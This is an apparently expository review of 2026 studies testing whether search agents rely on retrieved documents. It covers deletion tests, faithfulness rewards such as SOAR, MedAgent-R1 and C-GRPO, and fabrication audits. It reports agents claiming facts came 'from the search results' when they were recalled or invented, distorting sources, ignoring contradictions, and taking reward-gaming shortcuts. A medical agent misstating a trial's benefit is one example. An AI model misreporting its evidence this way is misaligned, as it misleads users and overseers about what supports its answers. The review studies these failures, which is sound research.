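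In the "Curious" trace, hiding the perfume passage should make a query about Britney Spears much less likely, unless the model already knew whose perfume it was. The method uses this score as a training reward, so when the model copies a fact from a passage into a thought, the copying counts as evidence that the model depends on the passage instead of hiding that dependence.

The score doesn't measure whether the agent read the passage correctly. For example, the Search-R1 agent that took the name Chandra Davis from a passage about the wrong television programme would probably score well.

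### What a changed answer can mean

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that replacement isn't a complete test of grounding. An unchanged answer is evidence that the agent depended little on the altered fact. A changed answer may come from reasoning about the evidence, from copying whatever name is in the right place, or from confusion caused by the edit. D-Inv scores all three the same, so an agent could improve its score by becoming easier to confuse.

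One of their own results suggests that this matters. They scored 1,024 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA using only answers that followed a search. If f is the share of answers that followed the change and i is the share that stayed the same, the average score is:

0.6 + 0.4 × f − 0.3 × i

Search-G1 scored 0.655. Since f and i can't add up to more than 1, at most about 51% of its answers followed the planted fact. If i was 3.1%, as on the full benchmark, about 16% followed it and roughly four fifths changed to something else.

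Search-R1 scored 0.534, which is possible only if at least 22% of its answers stayed the same, but its D-Inv on the full benchmark was 5.8%. A sample this large shouldn't differ so much by chance. Search-G1 also made 1.58 searches per question in this evaluation, compared with 2.81 on the full benchmark, so something else about the set-up must have changed. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Until someone does, the ranking of the agents is more reliable than the claim that only a few percent of answers ignore the evidence. Even the ranking isn't fully stable, since Search-R1 scored below the untrained agent (0.608) here but had the better D-Inv.

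Random variation can also change an answer. The deletion test compares an answer the model sampled with some randomness to a new one it generated by always picking the most likely next token. When Cheng and colleagues used the same procedure for both answers, 93–96% of the labels stayed the same, so the difference in procedure accounts for only a small part of the measured dependence.

Removing the evidence causes a larger problem when the agent can keep searching. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), the Harbin and Xiaohongshu study of agents that mostly confirm what they know, removed every supporting document from the BrowseComp-Plus collection but left the irrelevant and misleading ones. Without tools, six large models answered an average of 26.1% of questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. With search but no supporting documents, they averaged 6.2%. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%.

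These models could often produce the answer from memory, but fruitless searching kept them from giving it. If such a model had answered correctly with the full collection, this kind of deletion would change its answer and make it look dependent on the evidence. Search-G1's test avoids most of this problem by deleting the passages after the agent has finished searching.

### When the agent is right to ignore the document

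The replacement test inserts a false statement. An agent that recognizes it as false has good reason to keep its answer, but scores only 0.3, while an agent that repeats it scores 1.0. In Yang and colleagues' experiment with copied false claims, by contrast, switching to the false claim counted as a failure.

*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) describes a real case in which an answer was wrong because it followed its source. In May 2024, a search engine advised people to add glue to pizza sauce, repeating a joke from a forum thread. An agent that ignored the thread would have served users better. But relying on a model's memory is also risky, because models know much less about obscure subjects than popular ones.

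A better test would show whether the agent noticed the conflict. An agent that wrote "this page says Tulsa, but I recall McComb" would be using its evidence more carefully than one that gave either answer without mentioning the conflict. D-Inv can't capture this difference because it scores only the answer. Researchers could reduce the problem by replacing obscure facts with plausible alternatives, which the agent would have little reason to doubt.

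### What people found in the passages

For each of six agents based on the 3-billion-parameter model, Cheng and colleagues also had three annotators judge directly whether the retrieved evidence supported each of 180 correct answers that followed a search. The annotators agreed well (kappa 0.79).

| Agent | Fully supported | Partly supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted search | 40.0% | 38.9% | 21.1% |
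| Search-R1 | 47.2% | 35.6% | 17.2% |
| Search-E1 | 56.1% | 31.7% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5 Judge | 67.8% | 23.9% | 8.3% |
| Search-G1 without the dependence reward | 45.0% | 36.7% | 18.3% |
| Search-G1 | 73.3% | 21.7% | 5.0% |

This is stronger evidence than the replacement test because it involves no edited documents and no learned score. The choice of answers can't explain the gap between Search-R1 and Search-G1 (31 unsupported answers against 9), but it could explain the smaller gap between Search-G1 and GPT-5 Judge (9 against 15).

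Outcome reward didn't make support worse in this comparison. Search-R1 had slightly fewer unsupported answers than the untrained agent, though the difference of 7 in 180 could be due to chance. The grounded share also mostly rose with training in Liu and colleagues' string-based hit test.

Search-R1's D-Inv was below 6% on both benchmarks, which seems low given the audit. If 17% of its correct answers had no support, and many of those came from memory, changing the documents should have left many of them unchanged. One possible explanation is that the replacement test can edit only documents that contain the answer, so it may have excluded traces without one, which are the traces that the hit test counts as correct but unsupported. Alternatively, the agent may have copied the right name from passages that mentioned it without supporting the answer.

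Each agent's 180 answers came from questions it got right, so an agent could look better by being correct on easier questions. Cheng and colleagues therefore also compared agents on the same 600 NQ questions:

| Outcome | Search-R1 | GPT-5 Judge | Search-G1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without searching | 9% | 11% | 12% |
| Correct, fully supported | 15% | 21% | 20% |
| Correct, partly supported | 7% | 7% | 8% |
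| Correct, unsupported | 6% | 3% | 3% |
| Incorrect | 63% | 58% | 57% |

Here Search-G1 and GPT-5 Judge are nearly tied. The paper's combined score gives full credit for correct answers made without a search and half credit for partial support, and on that score Search-G1 leads 36.0% to 35.5%. If the answers made without a search are left out, GPT-5 Judge leads by about half a point. Even for Search-G1, fewer than half of the correct answers had full support from a retrieved document, so a user checking them would often have to look elsewhere.

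### Turning the deletion test into a reward

Running the deletion test on every rollout would take a lot of computation. Search-G1 instead predicts the test's result from the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token. Cheng and colleagues run the deletion test on traces from 300 separate questions. They then train a small classifier, which they call a readout, to predict from the hidden state at the end of an answer whether deletion would change that answer. A second readout predicts from the prompt whether the agent could answer without searching.

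A correct answer after one search then earns:

reward = 1 + 0.6 × d × n

Here d is the predicted dependence and n is the predicted need to search, both between 0 and 1. Searching more than once lowers the reward by 0.02. A correct answer without a search gets a reward of 1 + 0.5 × (1 − n), and a wrong answer gets 0.05. If n is 0.9, a correct answer after a search gets about 1.49 when d is 0.9 and about 1.05 when d is 0.1. This difference is a much stronger incentive than the one in VERITAS, where faithful thoughts could add at most 0.07 to the reward.

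The readout predicts the deletion labels well at first but becomes outdated as training changes the model. Its accuracy here is the chance that it ranks a random dependent trace above a random independent one, so guessing would score 50%. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the accuracy of a fixed readout had fallen to 59% by training step 150, while a readout refitted to the current model reached 88%. Search-G1 therefore aims to refit its readouts every 25 steps, because otherwise much of the reward for dependence would soon be close to random.

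The dependence term seems to account for most of the improvement in support. Removing it raised the unsupported share from 5.0% to 18.3% in the human audit but lowered exact match on 2WikiMultiHopQA only from 36.8% to 35.4%. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) similarly found that training a medical agent without faithfulness rewards made it fabricate far more citations but changed its accuracy little.

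*Proof-of-Use* puts changed evidence into the reward more directly. After each search, its agent (PoU) has to state whether the results were helpful and cite the documents it means to use. The reward averages three parts:

- **Citations:** the agent gains a point if its verdict and citations are consistent and the cited documents exist, and loses one otherwise.
- **Changed evidence:** if the agent found the results helpful, the program replaces the cited text with unrelated snippets and rewards a fall in the probability of "yes". If it found them unhelpful, the program inserts a relevant-looking snippet and rewards a rise.
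- **Answer:** a judge checks whether the cited evidence supports the answer, and correctness counts for more as training progresses.

The second part tests the agent's judgment of the search results, not its answer, so an agent could learn to recognize relevant text and still answer from memory. The inserted snippet doesn't have to be true, so an agent can be rewarded for judging a plausible falsehood helpful.

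The paper reports good accuracy but no equivalent of D-Inv, so it doesn't establish how much PoU's answers depend on documents. Its most direct evidence is one example in which the researchers replaced a search result with the word "content". DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information, while PoU marked the result as unhelpful and decided to try another tool. The paper describes this contrast as consistent but gives no count. PoU had also trained on GPT-5 traces in the same format before reinforcement learning, so it may have learned by imitation to reject useless results.

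### Moving a citation with four words

Researchers can also change the documents and check whether the citations change, rather than the answer. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, gave models five passages and asked for one citation per sentence. They then copied four words from the model's answer into a passage the model hadn't cited and ran the model again.

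In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in "The Dark Knight" and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary instead of the article, which was still available.

The study compares three trained agents with the Qwen2.5-7B model they all started from, a comparison the VERITAS study lacked. For the untrained model, 9–15% of citations moved on three Wikipedia datasets, and 2.9% moved on one web-text dataset. Search-R1 and ReSearch showed no detectable difference from the untrained model. R-Search did slightly worse, but the difference was clear only on the web dataset, where it was 3.0 points. The study was large enough to detect a change of about 7 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller improvement.

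Khan and Bhuyan call the citations that moved unfaithful, but the test doesn't establish this. The model may have taken the answer from the Ledger article both times and then attached the wrong citation number. The new passage does contain the planted words, so the model might treat it as a source. The agents also weren't allowed to search, and Search-R1 declined to answer up to 52% of the questions in a dataset. The most reasonable interpretation is that citations are easy to move, and that training for correct answers didn't noticeably fix this.

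One of their checks shows why all tests of this kind should compare the rate of change with the rate for an unedited rerun. In another version, they planted the words in a passage that each answer already cited for a different sentence. Afterwards, 79–90% of the answers cited that passage, so the planted words had, if anything, reduced the number. Without the earlier rate, this result would look like a huge effect.

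### Documents that help without containing the answer

The tests so far treat the retrieved text as one block or change only the answer in it. A document can also matter because it tells the agent what to search for next. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) gives the example of a question about the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. The agent's first search found a passage that named Linda Lingle but not her party. The agent put her name in its next query and found the party. The hit test would give the first passage no credit, as with the passage about Jane Siberry.

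To measure this, they ran a Qwen2.5-7B agent, prompted but not trained to search, on 1,000 HotpotQA questions. They deleted each document the agent read, one at a time, kept everything before it and let the agent continue. This gave 23,322 comparisons. They scored each deletion by its combined effect on the final answer, the quality of the next query's results and the number of turns. Separately, they tested whether each document helped a model that saw only that document and the question.

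The two measures were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.026. "Bridge" documents, which helped the agent's run but not the isolated reader, made up 35.7% of all documents. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues point out that this percentage adds little. Only 3.3% of documents helped the isolated reader and 36.9% helped the run, so if the measures were unrelated, the expected share of bridge documents would be 96.7% × 36.9%, or about 35.7%.

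The paper presents a second analysis, which uses search-engine scores instead of the isolated reader, as stronger evidence. In this analysis, 27.2% of documents were bridge documents, meaning they had low search scores but helped the run. But 72.9% of all documents had low search scores and 37.1% helped the run, so about 27.0% would again do both if the two measures were unrelated.

It is also doubtful that a third of the documents were needed. Deleting a document raised the answer's F1 by about 2 points on average, and the typical deletion had no effect on any of the three parts of the score. Some documents may have seemed to help only because an agent's path varies after any small change to its input. Deleting passages that couldn't matter, such as ones about an unrelated subject, would show how often this happens.

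There is better evidence for how such documents help. Names typical of the documents needed for a question appeared in the agent's next query 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in other documents. The researchers couldn't establish that these names came mainly from bridge documents, but the pattern fits the Lingle example.

Search-G1's deletion test can't isolate this kind of contribution. It removes all the passages at once, just before the agent answers, but leaves in place a query that already contains Lingle's name. To find out whether the agent needed the first passage, a test would have to delete it before the agent writes that query, then let the search run again.

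## Evidence that agents invent or misreport

Rerunning an agent with different documents tests what its answer depends on, but not whether it describes those documents truthfully. *SOAR* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) includes a Search-R1 trace in which the agent answers correctly but misreports its evidence. The question was where the parties signed the Louisiana Purchase in 1803. The agent retrieved three passages covering the price, the date of signing, the Senate's ratification and the transfer ceremonies in New Orleans and St. Louis. None mentioned Paris, but the agent wrote that it knew "from the search results" that the signing took place there, and gave Paris as its answer.

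Huang and colleagues describe the answer as correct by chance, but it more likely came from the model's training, since the fact is well known. The statement about Paris is true, but the claim about where it came from is false.

In another of their traces, Search-R1 had to decide which of two films came out first, "Ek Ladka Ek Ladki" or "The Original Latin Kings of Comedy". Its only search returned a 1992 release date for the first film and nothing about the second. The agent wrote that it had "found" a date of 1978 for the second film, which came out in 2002, and so it chose the wrong one. It could have searched again or admitted that a date was missing. *Demystifying Deep Search* evaluated 25 stronger models and found that even they almost never declined to answer when they should have.

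### Four kinds of misreporting

Researchers often call all such cases fabrication or hallucination, but they include at least four different faults:

- **Inventing a document's content:** the agent reports a finding that no document contains and that is false, such as the 1978 release date.
- **Distorting a document:** the agent changes what a real document states. One Search-R1 agent read that Chandra Davis had won "Flavor of Love" and reported that she had won "The Rap Game".
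- **Ignoring a contradiction:** the agent retrieves facts that rule out its answer and keeps the answer anyway. An example involving Bruno Mars comes later in this section.
- **Presenting a memory as a finding:** the agent recalls a true fact and claims to have read it, as with Paris.

Invention and misattributed memory may come from the same process. When Huang and colleagues had their own agent list what it remembered about the second film, it also gave the date 1978. That agent was trained differently from Search-R1, but the shared date suggests a false memory rather than a date made up on the spot. In both Search-R1 traces, the agent probably filled a gap from memory and attributed the information to the search results. The outcome reward function rewarded this in the first trace but not the second, because only the first memory was correct.

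### Showing the agent its own memory

SOAR is meant to show when the agent uses its memory. Each time the agent issues a query, the search engine returns three passages as usual. The software also gives the model the query without the rest of the trace and tells it to list relevant facts from memory. The agent then receives the facts labelled internal and the passages labelled external, and has to state which it is using before it answers.

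The training reward is:

reward = exact match + 0.2 × valid format + 0.1 × source match

A string comparison checks whether the agent's answer agrees with the list it named as its source, and the agent receives the source-match reward if it does. Suppose the internal list mentions Paris and the passages don't. A correctly formatted answer of "Paris" receives a reward of 1.3 if the agent attributes it to memory and 1.2 if the agent attributes it to the search.

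GRPO can amplify this small difference because it divides by the spread of rewards within a group. If all five rollouts answer Paris but two name the wrong source, the three that name the right source get an advantage of about +0.82 and the other two get about −1.22. Without the source match, all five would have the same reward and the model would learn nothing from the question. In a group with both right and wrong answers, the source match has much less influence than correctness.

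The agent declares one source for the whole trace, although Huang and colleagues describe their method as aligning each reasoning step with its declared source. The agent therefore can't accurately label an answer that combines a remembered fact with a retrieved one. Credit assignment is also less precise than the paper suggests, since every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. An honest "internal" label gets the same reward as an honest "external" one, so the source match rewards the agent for disclosing its source rather than for relying on documents.

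To measure fabrication, GPT-5.6-Sol judged whether the reasoning or the answer depended on facts in the information the agent received. The table gives the share of traces from 3-billion-parameter agents that were judged fabricated.

| Agent | Correct answers | Wrong answers | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 7.6% | 24.1% | 16.1% |
| SOAR without the source reward | 2.8% | 10.8% | 6.8% |
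| SOAR | 1.3% | 6.9% | 4.1% |

Two other trained agents fell between Search-R1 and SOAR. IKEA, which learns to search only when its memory is insufficient, was at about 13%, and AutoRefine, which condenses its search results before using them, was at about 11%. The rates in the table imply that a little under a quarter of Search-R1's fabricated traces ended in a correct answer. Outcome reward therefore already gave most of them no credit, though only because their answers were wrong.

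Most of the improvement came from showing the agent its memory, which makes the comparison with Search-R1 doubtful. SOAR puts the remembered facts inside the same information block that the judge treats as evidence. If the judge saw the whole block, it would pass a SOAR agent that recalled Paris but fail a Search-R1 agent that did the same, though neither had a supporting document. Huang and colleagues don't mention removing the remembered facts before judging. The drop from 6.8% to 4.1% is more reliable evidence, because both of those agents received their memories in the same form.

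People also agreed with 197 of 200 of the judge's decisions, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because they were reviewing decisions already made and most traces in the study weren't fabricated. A judge that approved every trace would have been right about 84% of the time on Search-R1 and 96% on SOAR. Kappa would have corrected for this, but the paper doesn't report it.

SOAR also answered more questions correctly than Search-R1, with an average exact match of 41.4% compared with 37.2%. At 7 billion parameters, the figures were 44.8% and 41.5%. Huang and colleagues attribute such gains to faithfulness, but the list of remembered facts also gives the agent a second source of information, which could help whether or not the agent reports its sources accurately.

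One experiment supports the explanation that agents fabricate because rewarding correct answers teaches them to bypass unhelpful documents. It took questions that the model could answer from memory, amounting to 5% of the training examples, and replaced the correct passages with misleading ones. On these questions an agent did best by ignoring what it had read. Search-R1's fabrication rate rose from 16.1% to 18.2%, and SOAR's rose from 4.1% to 4.4%. These increases are modest but consistent with the explanation.

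### A medical agent before and after outcome training

Unlike SOAR, MedAgent-R1 allows a comparison of the same model before and after reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B on 38,000 example traces, keeping only those with correct answers and well-supported evidence. They then continued training with either an outcome reward or a reward that also checked faithfulness. The agent searches clinical guidelines, a medical knowledge graph and research abstracts. It then writes an evidence summary, in which every claim must cite a numbered search result, and gives its answer.

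A claim counts as fabricated if it has no citation or if GPT-5.5 judges that none of the results it cites supports it. Evidence completeness measures how well the agent's claims match those that physicians wrote for the same questions.

| Training | Accuracy | Fabrication rate | Evidence completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 69.6% | 16.5% | 65.1 |
| Outcome reward added | 74.6% | 31.8% | 58.7 |
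| Faithfulness reward added | 75.1% | 4.7% | 82.6 |

Outcome training nearly doubled the fabrication rate while improving accuracy. The same happened with a 14-billion-parameter model, whose fabrication rate rose from 15.2% to 30.5%. This is stronger evidence of harm than the VERITAS study provides, because that study never scored an untrained model. It also seems to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' human audit, in which Search-R1 had slightly fewer unsupported answers than the untrained agent. But the audit judged whether passages supported the final answer, whereas Chen and colleagues judged every claim in a written justification, so an agent could improve on the first measure while getting worse on the second.

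The word "fabrication" may exaggerate what went wrong, however. Across the models in the study, the share of claims with a citation ranged from 72% to 98%, with a median of 87%. Uncited claims count as fabricated, so a model that cites only 72% of its claims must have a fabrication rate of at least 28%. In the paper's full comparison of 14 systems, only the outcome-trained agent has a rate that high. If the range covers those systems, uncited claims account for at least 28 points of the agent's 31.8% rate, and citations that don't support the claim account for fewer than 4. Supervised training had taught the agent to cite its sources, but the new reward gave no credit for citations, so outcome training may mostly have made the agent cite less often.

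The paper's main example fits this interpretation. The question was how to first treat a man with type 2 diabetes who had had a heart attack. The outcome-trained agent retrieved one guideline and correctly recommended metformin with empagliflozin. It cited the guideline for one claim and made two others without citations. One of these was that such drugs had reduced major cardiovascular events by 38% in a trial. The trial found a 14% reduction in those events, and the 38% was the reduction in cardiovascular deaths.

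This error is serious because it could lead a doctor to overestimate the drug's benefit. But the agent had never retrieved the trial, so it distorted a source from memory, and it didn't attach a false citation. The other uncited claim, about how the drug's use depends on kidney function, was close to the official label, yet it counts equally as fabricated.

Two physicians checked 300 cited claims and agreed with the judge, GPT-5.5, on 91.3% of them (kappa 0.82). They rejected 29.9% of the outcome-trained agent's claims and 5.2% of the faithfulness-trained agent's. Chen and colleagues deliberately included extra claims that the judge had flagged, so these rates don't estimate how often each agent fabricates. The check supports the judge's accuracy on cited claims but doesn't show how many of the 31.8 points came from missing citations.

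The faithfulness reward is far stricter than the one in VERITAS. An entailment model checks each claim against the results it cites, and a single failed claim removes all credit for a correct answer. With Chen and colleagues' weights, a trace with two relevant searches and well-supported claims might earn about 1.6 for a correct answer and 0.6 for a wrong one. A correct answer with one uncited claim would earn about −0.1, less than a wrong answer with well-supported claims.

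Removing this all-or-nothing condition, while still rewarding well-supported claims, raised the fabrication rate from 4.7% to 12.8%. The agent doesn't seem to have met the condition simply by writing less, since it covered more of the physicians' claims than before. The evaluation also used a different model from the one that supplied the training reward, which avoids the most obvious circularity in the VERITAS results. But both models checked whether each claim's own citation supports it, so the low rate is weak evidence about whether the agent misreports in other ways.

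### Replacing the evidence with irrelevant text

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the agents needed the evidence they retrieved. They gave each agent search results from other questions, or a message saying that the search had found nothing relevant.

| Training | Normal results | Irrelevant results | Loss | No results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 69.64% | 61.25% | 8.39 | 57.88% |
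| Outcome reward added | 74.56% | 69.38% | 5.18 | 67.75% |
| Faithfulness reward added | 75.12% | 58.50% | 16.62 | 54.63% |

They take the outcome-trained agent's small loss as proof that it largely ignores its evidence, and the faithfulness-trained agent's large loss to mean that it depends on its evidence.

The sizes of the losses are slightly uncertain. The test used 800 questions, but the normal accuracies are averages from the full benchmarks, and two of the three don't correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 800. The ranking is probably still correct, because the outcome-trained agent scored 11 points higher than the faithfulness-trained one on the same questions with irrelevant results, and their normal accuracies are nearly equal.

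The faithfulness-trained agent's larger loss is much less clearly a merit. Irrelevant text gives an agent no reason to abandon a correct belief. A doctor who opens the wrong chapter of a textbook should still know the usual first treatment for diabetes. By this standard the outcome-trained agent did better, because it could still draw on its medical knowledge when the search failed. The faithfulness-trained agent lost more than 20 points when it had no results, which would be a serious weakness in a hospital with an unreliable search system.

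Whether the larger loss in accuracy is justified depends on what the agent did when it didn't answer correctly. Its prompt includes an instruction to state when the evidence is insufficient. If the faithfulness-trained agent often did so and then picked an option with little confidence, some of the lost accuracy came from useful caution. If it confidently drew a wrong answer from an irrelevant passage, the loss was simply harmful. Accuracy scores don't distinguish these cases. They also don't reflect changes that cancel out, such as one answer becoming right as another becomes wrong.

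A small loss of accuracy doesn't establish misreporting either. An agent could receive an irrelevant passage, answer correctly and explain that it was relying on general medical knowledge. That would be the best response for many users, but in this test it would look like ignoring the evidence. Citing the passage as support would be misreporting. Chen and colleagues could have measured this by scoring the agents' citations when the results were irrelevant, but they report only accuracy.

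Stronger dependence on the retrieved guideline would be more clearly valuable if the guideline were relevant and newer than the model's training data. An agent that relied on its memory could then recommend a treatment that doctors had since abandoned. The experiment includes no case where a newer guideline contradicts the model's memory, so it doesn't test whether faithfulness training helps where it matters most. Chen and colleagues distinguish evidence that supports a claim from evidence that influenced a decision, and acknowledge that their method can enforce only the first.

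### Memory and contradictions in longer searches

The agents discussed so far made only a few searches per question. In *SearchAtlas*, Sang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied much longer traces, with a median of 103 queries for one agent on its hardest benchmark. They ran five agents on 270 questions each and turned each of the 1,350 traces into a graph. The graph connects the results of a search to any later query or part of the answer that uses them. It also connects a query or part of the answer to a separate node for prior knowledge if it contains something that came from neither the question nor an earlier result.

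An LLM draws most of these connections. On 100 graphs that people had checked, its F1 was 0.860 overall but only 0.758 for prior knowledge. The prior knowledge category includes memory as well as unsupported guesses, calculations and web addresses that the agent constructed itself.

Sang and colleagues combined three features of each graph into a score: how well the path of evidence suits the question, how many of the question's conditions it covers, and how little it relies on prior knowledge. Higher scores generally went with correct answers. They then examined 100 traces that were exceptions, 68 with high scores and wrong answers and 32 with low scores and correct answers.

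Among the 32 correct answers, excessive searching explained more cases than prior knowledge did, so at most 15 can have been prior-knowledge shortcuts. This figure doesn't estimate how often agents answer from memory, because the researchers selected traces with unusual scores, and the score penalizes prior knowledge.

On the two largest sets of questions, traces that relied less on prior knowledge were more often correct, but on a set of 25 questions whose conditions an agent could check separately, traces that relied on it more tended to be correct. With so few questions, the second result may be due to chance, but facts that an agent remembers are often true.

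In one of the 68 wrong answers, an agent linked the clues in a question to Bruno Mars and his duo Silk Sonic without evidence, then kept collecting material about them. Some of what it retrieved contradicted the question's conditions, but it didn't change its answer. The trace still scored well because the searches formed a coherent path to that answer. The audit counts such cases as settling on the wrong target and has no separate category for contradictions, so it doesn't measure how often agents ignore them. One agent, Qwen3-32B running in software built for another model, produced 32 of the 68 traces, so a count of contradictions would have depended heavily on that agent.

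### Which faults each method can detect

The methods differ both in what they catch and in whether they can name the fault they have caught.

| Fault | SOAR's judge | MedAgent-R1's citation check | SearchAtlas graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing a document's content | Yes, unless the invention appears in the memory list | Yes, in the evidence summary | Only if it enters a query or the answer |
| Distorting a document | Sometimes | Yes, if the claim cites the document | Not reliably |
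| Ignoring a contradiction | No | No | No, but the audit found an example |
| Presenting a memory as a finding | Yes, with the same exception | Yes, but it also flags honest uncited memories | It detects the memory, not the false attribution |

SOAR's judge may miss distortions because it checks whether reasoning depends on the retrieved facts, and a distorted claim does depend on them. The agent that wrongly named Chandra Davis the winner of "The Rap Game" took her name from a passage, so the judge could reasonably classify its reasoning as grounded. The citation check would reject the claim because the passage doesn't state that she won.

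The citation check also misses contradictions, because a claim passes if any one of its citations supports it, even if another search result states the opposite. Detecting contradictions would require comparing each claim with everything the agent retrieved, which is a lot of text when an agent makes 100 searches. Some apparent contradictions would also turn out to concern a different person or date.

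These checks can't distinguish inventions from true memories, because none of them tests whether an unsupported claim is true. SOAR's judge is explicitly told to ignore whether the answer is correct, so it would give the same label to the agent that misdated a film and the one that correctly stated from memory where the Louisiana Purchase was signed.

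## Requiring a cited chain of evidence during training

The checks for misreporting apply only to claims that an agent makes, so an agent can pass them by leaving out the parts of the question it never checked. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) introduces a reward designed to discourage this. A correct answer gets a higher reward if the agent names the people, places and things that the question only described, and cites pages linking them to the answer. An agent trained with this reward supported more of each question's conditions than one trained on outcome reward. Even when it answered correctly, though, about half of the conditions had no complete chain of citations to the answer.

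### Answering from the last few conditions

One of the training questions asks who took over a certain road in the early 1970s. It identifies the road through a chain of clues, starting with a body that raises money for three health organizations. One of these organizations is a hospital whose name suggests "God's guesthouse", and it moved to the site of a former religious college in a city known for its stone buildings. The city's buses connect to an intercity depot with access to a major highway. The road was once a scenic stretch of that highway beside an international river.

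An agent trained on outcome reward alone skipped most of this. It found the Thousand Islands Parkway in Ontario and a page reporting that the St. Lawrence Parks Commission took over the road in 1970. The city was Kingston, but the agent considered only Ottawa and St. Paul, didn't settle on either, and treated the transfer of the road as "the core". It still received the full outcome reward because its answer was correct.

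Zhang and colleagues call this a shortcut, and argue that agents that learn it do worse on questions that can't be answered without every condition. In their example, the agent must find the nationality of a journalist whom a spy helped with research for a novel. After 37 rounds, the outcome-trained agent still hadn't identified the spy. It picked David Ignatius, an American columnist who writes spy novels, and answered "American", but the reference answer was "Australian". This looks more like giving up than taking a shortcut, since the agent's last thought was a string of guesses.

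### Scoring one question

Before training, a language model splits each question into statements that each express a single fact, with placeholders for the hidden entities. The Kingston question could be split like this:

| | Statement | Entities to name |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The fundraising body supports three health organizations, including the hospital. | Body, hospital |
| 2 | The hospital's name suggests "God's guesthouse". | Hospital |
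| 3 | The hospital later occupied the site of a religious college in the city. | Hospital, college, city |
| 4 | The city is famed for its stone buildings after a major fire. | City |
| 5 | The city was once a country's capital. | City |
| 6 | The city's buses serve a royal military school. | City, school |
| 7 | The city's buses connect to a depot on a boulevard named after a historical figure. | City, depot |
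| 8 | The depot gives access to a major east-west highway. | Depot, highway |
| 9 | A scenic stretch of the highway beside an international river became a separate road. | Highway, river, road |
| 10 | The new authority took over the road in the early 1970s. | Road, authority |

During training, an LLM judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, and a simple program then make three checks on each rollout:

1. The judge looks for the name of every hidden entity in the agent's final response. A statement passes only if the response names all of its entities.
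2. The judge reads the text that the agent retrieved from its cited pages and decides whether it fully supports each remaining statement, with the agent's names filled in.
3. The program starts from the answer and moves between supported statements that share an entity. It keeps only the statements it can reach.

The score is the fraction of statements that remain. The shortcut response named the highway, the river, the parkway and the Commission, so only statements 9 and 10 could pass. If its pages support both, it scores 2/10, or 0.2. An agent trained with the new reward took 41 rounds on the same question and named everything from the University Hospitals Kingston Foundation to the Commission, so it scores 1.0 if its pages support all ten statements.

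The third check stops an agent from earning points for entities that fit a statement but are unrelated to the agent's answer. It can also penalize an agent harshly for a single unsupported statement. Statement 8 is the only link between Kingston and the highway, so if the cited pages didn't support it, the other nine statements would still have support but only two would connect to the answer. The thorough agent would then score 0.2, the same as the agent that never found the city.

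### Mixing the score with the outcome reward

Citation-aware GRPO (C-GRPO) adds the statement score only for correct answers:

reward = 0.7 × outcome + 0.3 × outcome × (statement score / best statement score in the group)

The agent therefore receives no reward for a wrong answer, however well documented, and a reward between 0.7 and 1 for a correct one. The bonus for documentation is far larger than in VERITAS.

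The effect on the shortcut depends on how hard the question is. Each group has eight rollouts. If only two are correct, a shortcut scoring 0.2 and a thorough rollout scoring 1.0, they earn rewards of 0.76 and 1.00. Their advantages are about +1.40 and +2.02, so training still reinforces the shortcut, but less strongly. If all eight are correct and seven take the shortcut, the thorough rollout's advantage is +2.65 and each shortcut's is −0.38. The method therefore penalizes shortcuts mainly on questions the agent already answers reliably. If all eight take the same shortcut, they tie for the best score and all earn 1, so the model learns nothing from the question.

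### Accuracy

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 30 billion parameters, first on example traces and then on 2,234 synthetic questions. The table gives accuracy on four sets of difficult search questions, with each trace limited to 128,000 tokens. GPT-5-Chat judged the answers.

| Agent | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, supervised only | 14.1% | 16.6% | 44.3% | 46.0% | 30.3% |
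| 4B, outcome reward | 14.7% | 17.5% | 41.3% | 41.1% | 28.7% |
| 4B, C-GRPO | 17.5% | 24.7% | 54.0% | 50.2% | 36.6% |
| 30B, supervised only | 20.5% | 24.7% | 54.3% | 50.8% | 37.6% |
| 30B, outcome reward | 18.9% | 26.1% | 52.0% | 51.1% | 37.0% |
| 30B, C-GRPO | 24.8% | 33.3% | 57.7% | 56.3% | 43.0% |

Outcome training gave no average gain at this length. At 64,000 tokens, the limit during training, it raised the averages by about 5 and 6 points, and C-GRPO's further advantage was smaller (5.1 and 2.6 points). Zhang and colleagues attribute the lost benefit at the longer length to shortcuts. This is consistent with the training logs, in which the outcome-trained agents made fewer and fewer tool calls while the C-GRPO agents made more after an initial fall. Both methods gave zero reward to rollouts over the limit, which may also have taught the agents to stop early, but only C-GRPO gave them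 an incentive to keep checking.

In *EG-GRPO*, a second group (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) retrained both methods on the same base models with different questions and found smaller gains. C-GRPO beat outcome reward by an average of 1.3 points at 4 billion parameters and 1.8 at 30 billion across five benchmarks, but lost by 2.0 and 2.5 points on one of them. The group was testing C-GRPO as a rival to its own method, so it may have tuned C-GRPO less carefully.

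### How many statements the agents supported

The direct measurement of support comes from BrowseComp questions that all three 30-billion-parameter agents answered correctly. These questions averaged 10.1 statements.

| Agent | Pages cited | Statements with all entities named | Supported | Connected to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 3.8 | 8.0 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Outcome reward | 3.5 | 7.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
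| C-GRPO | 4.3 | 8.2 | 6.6 | 5.2 |

C-GRPO connected 51% of the statements to the answer, compared with 40% for outcome reward. C-GRPO was trained to increase this share, so the comparison is circular in the same way as the VERITAS results.

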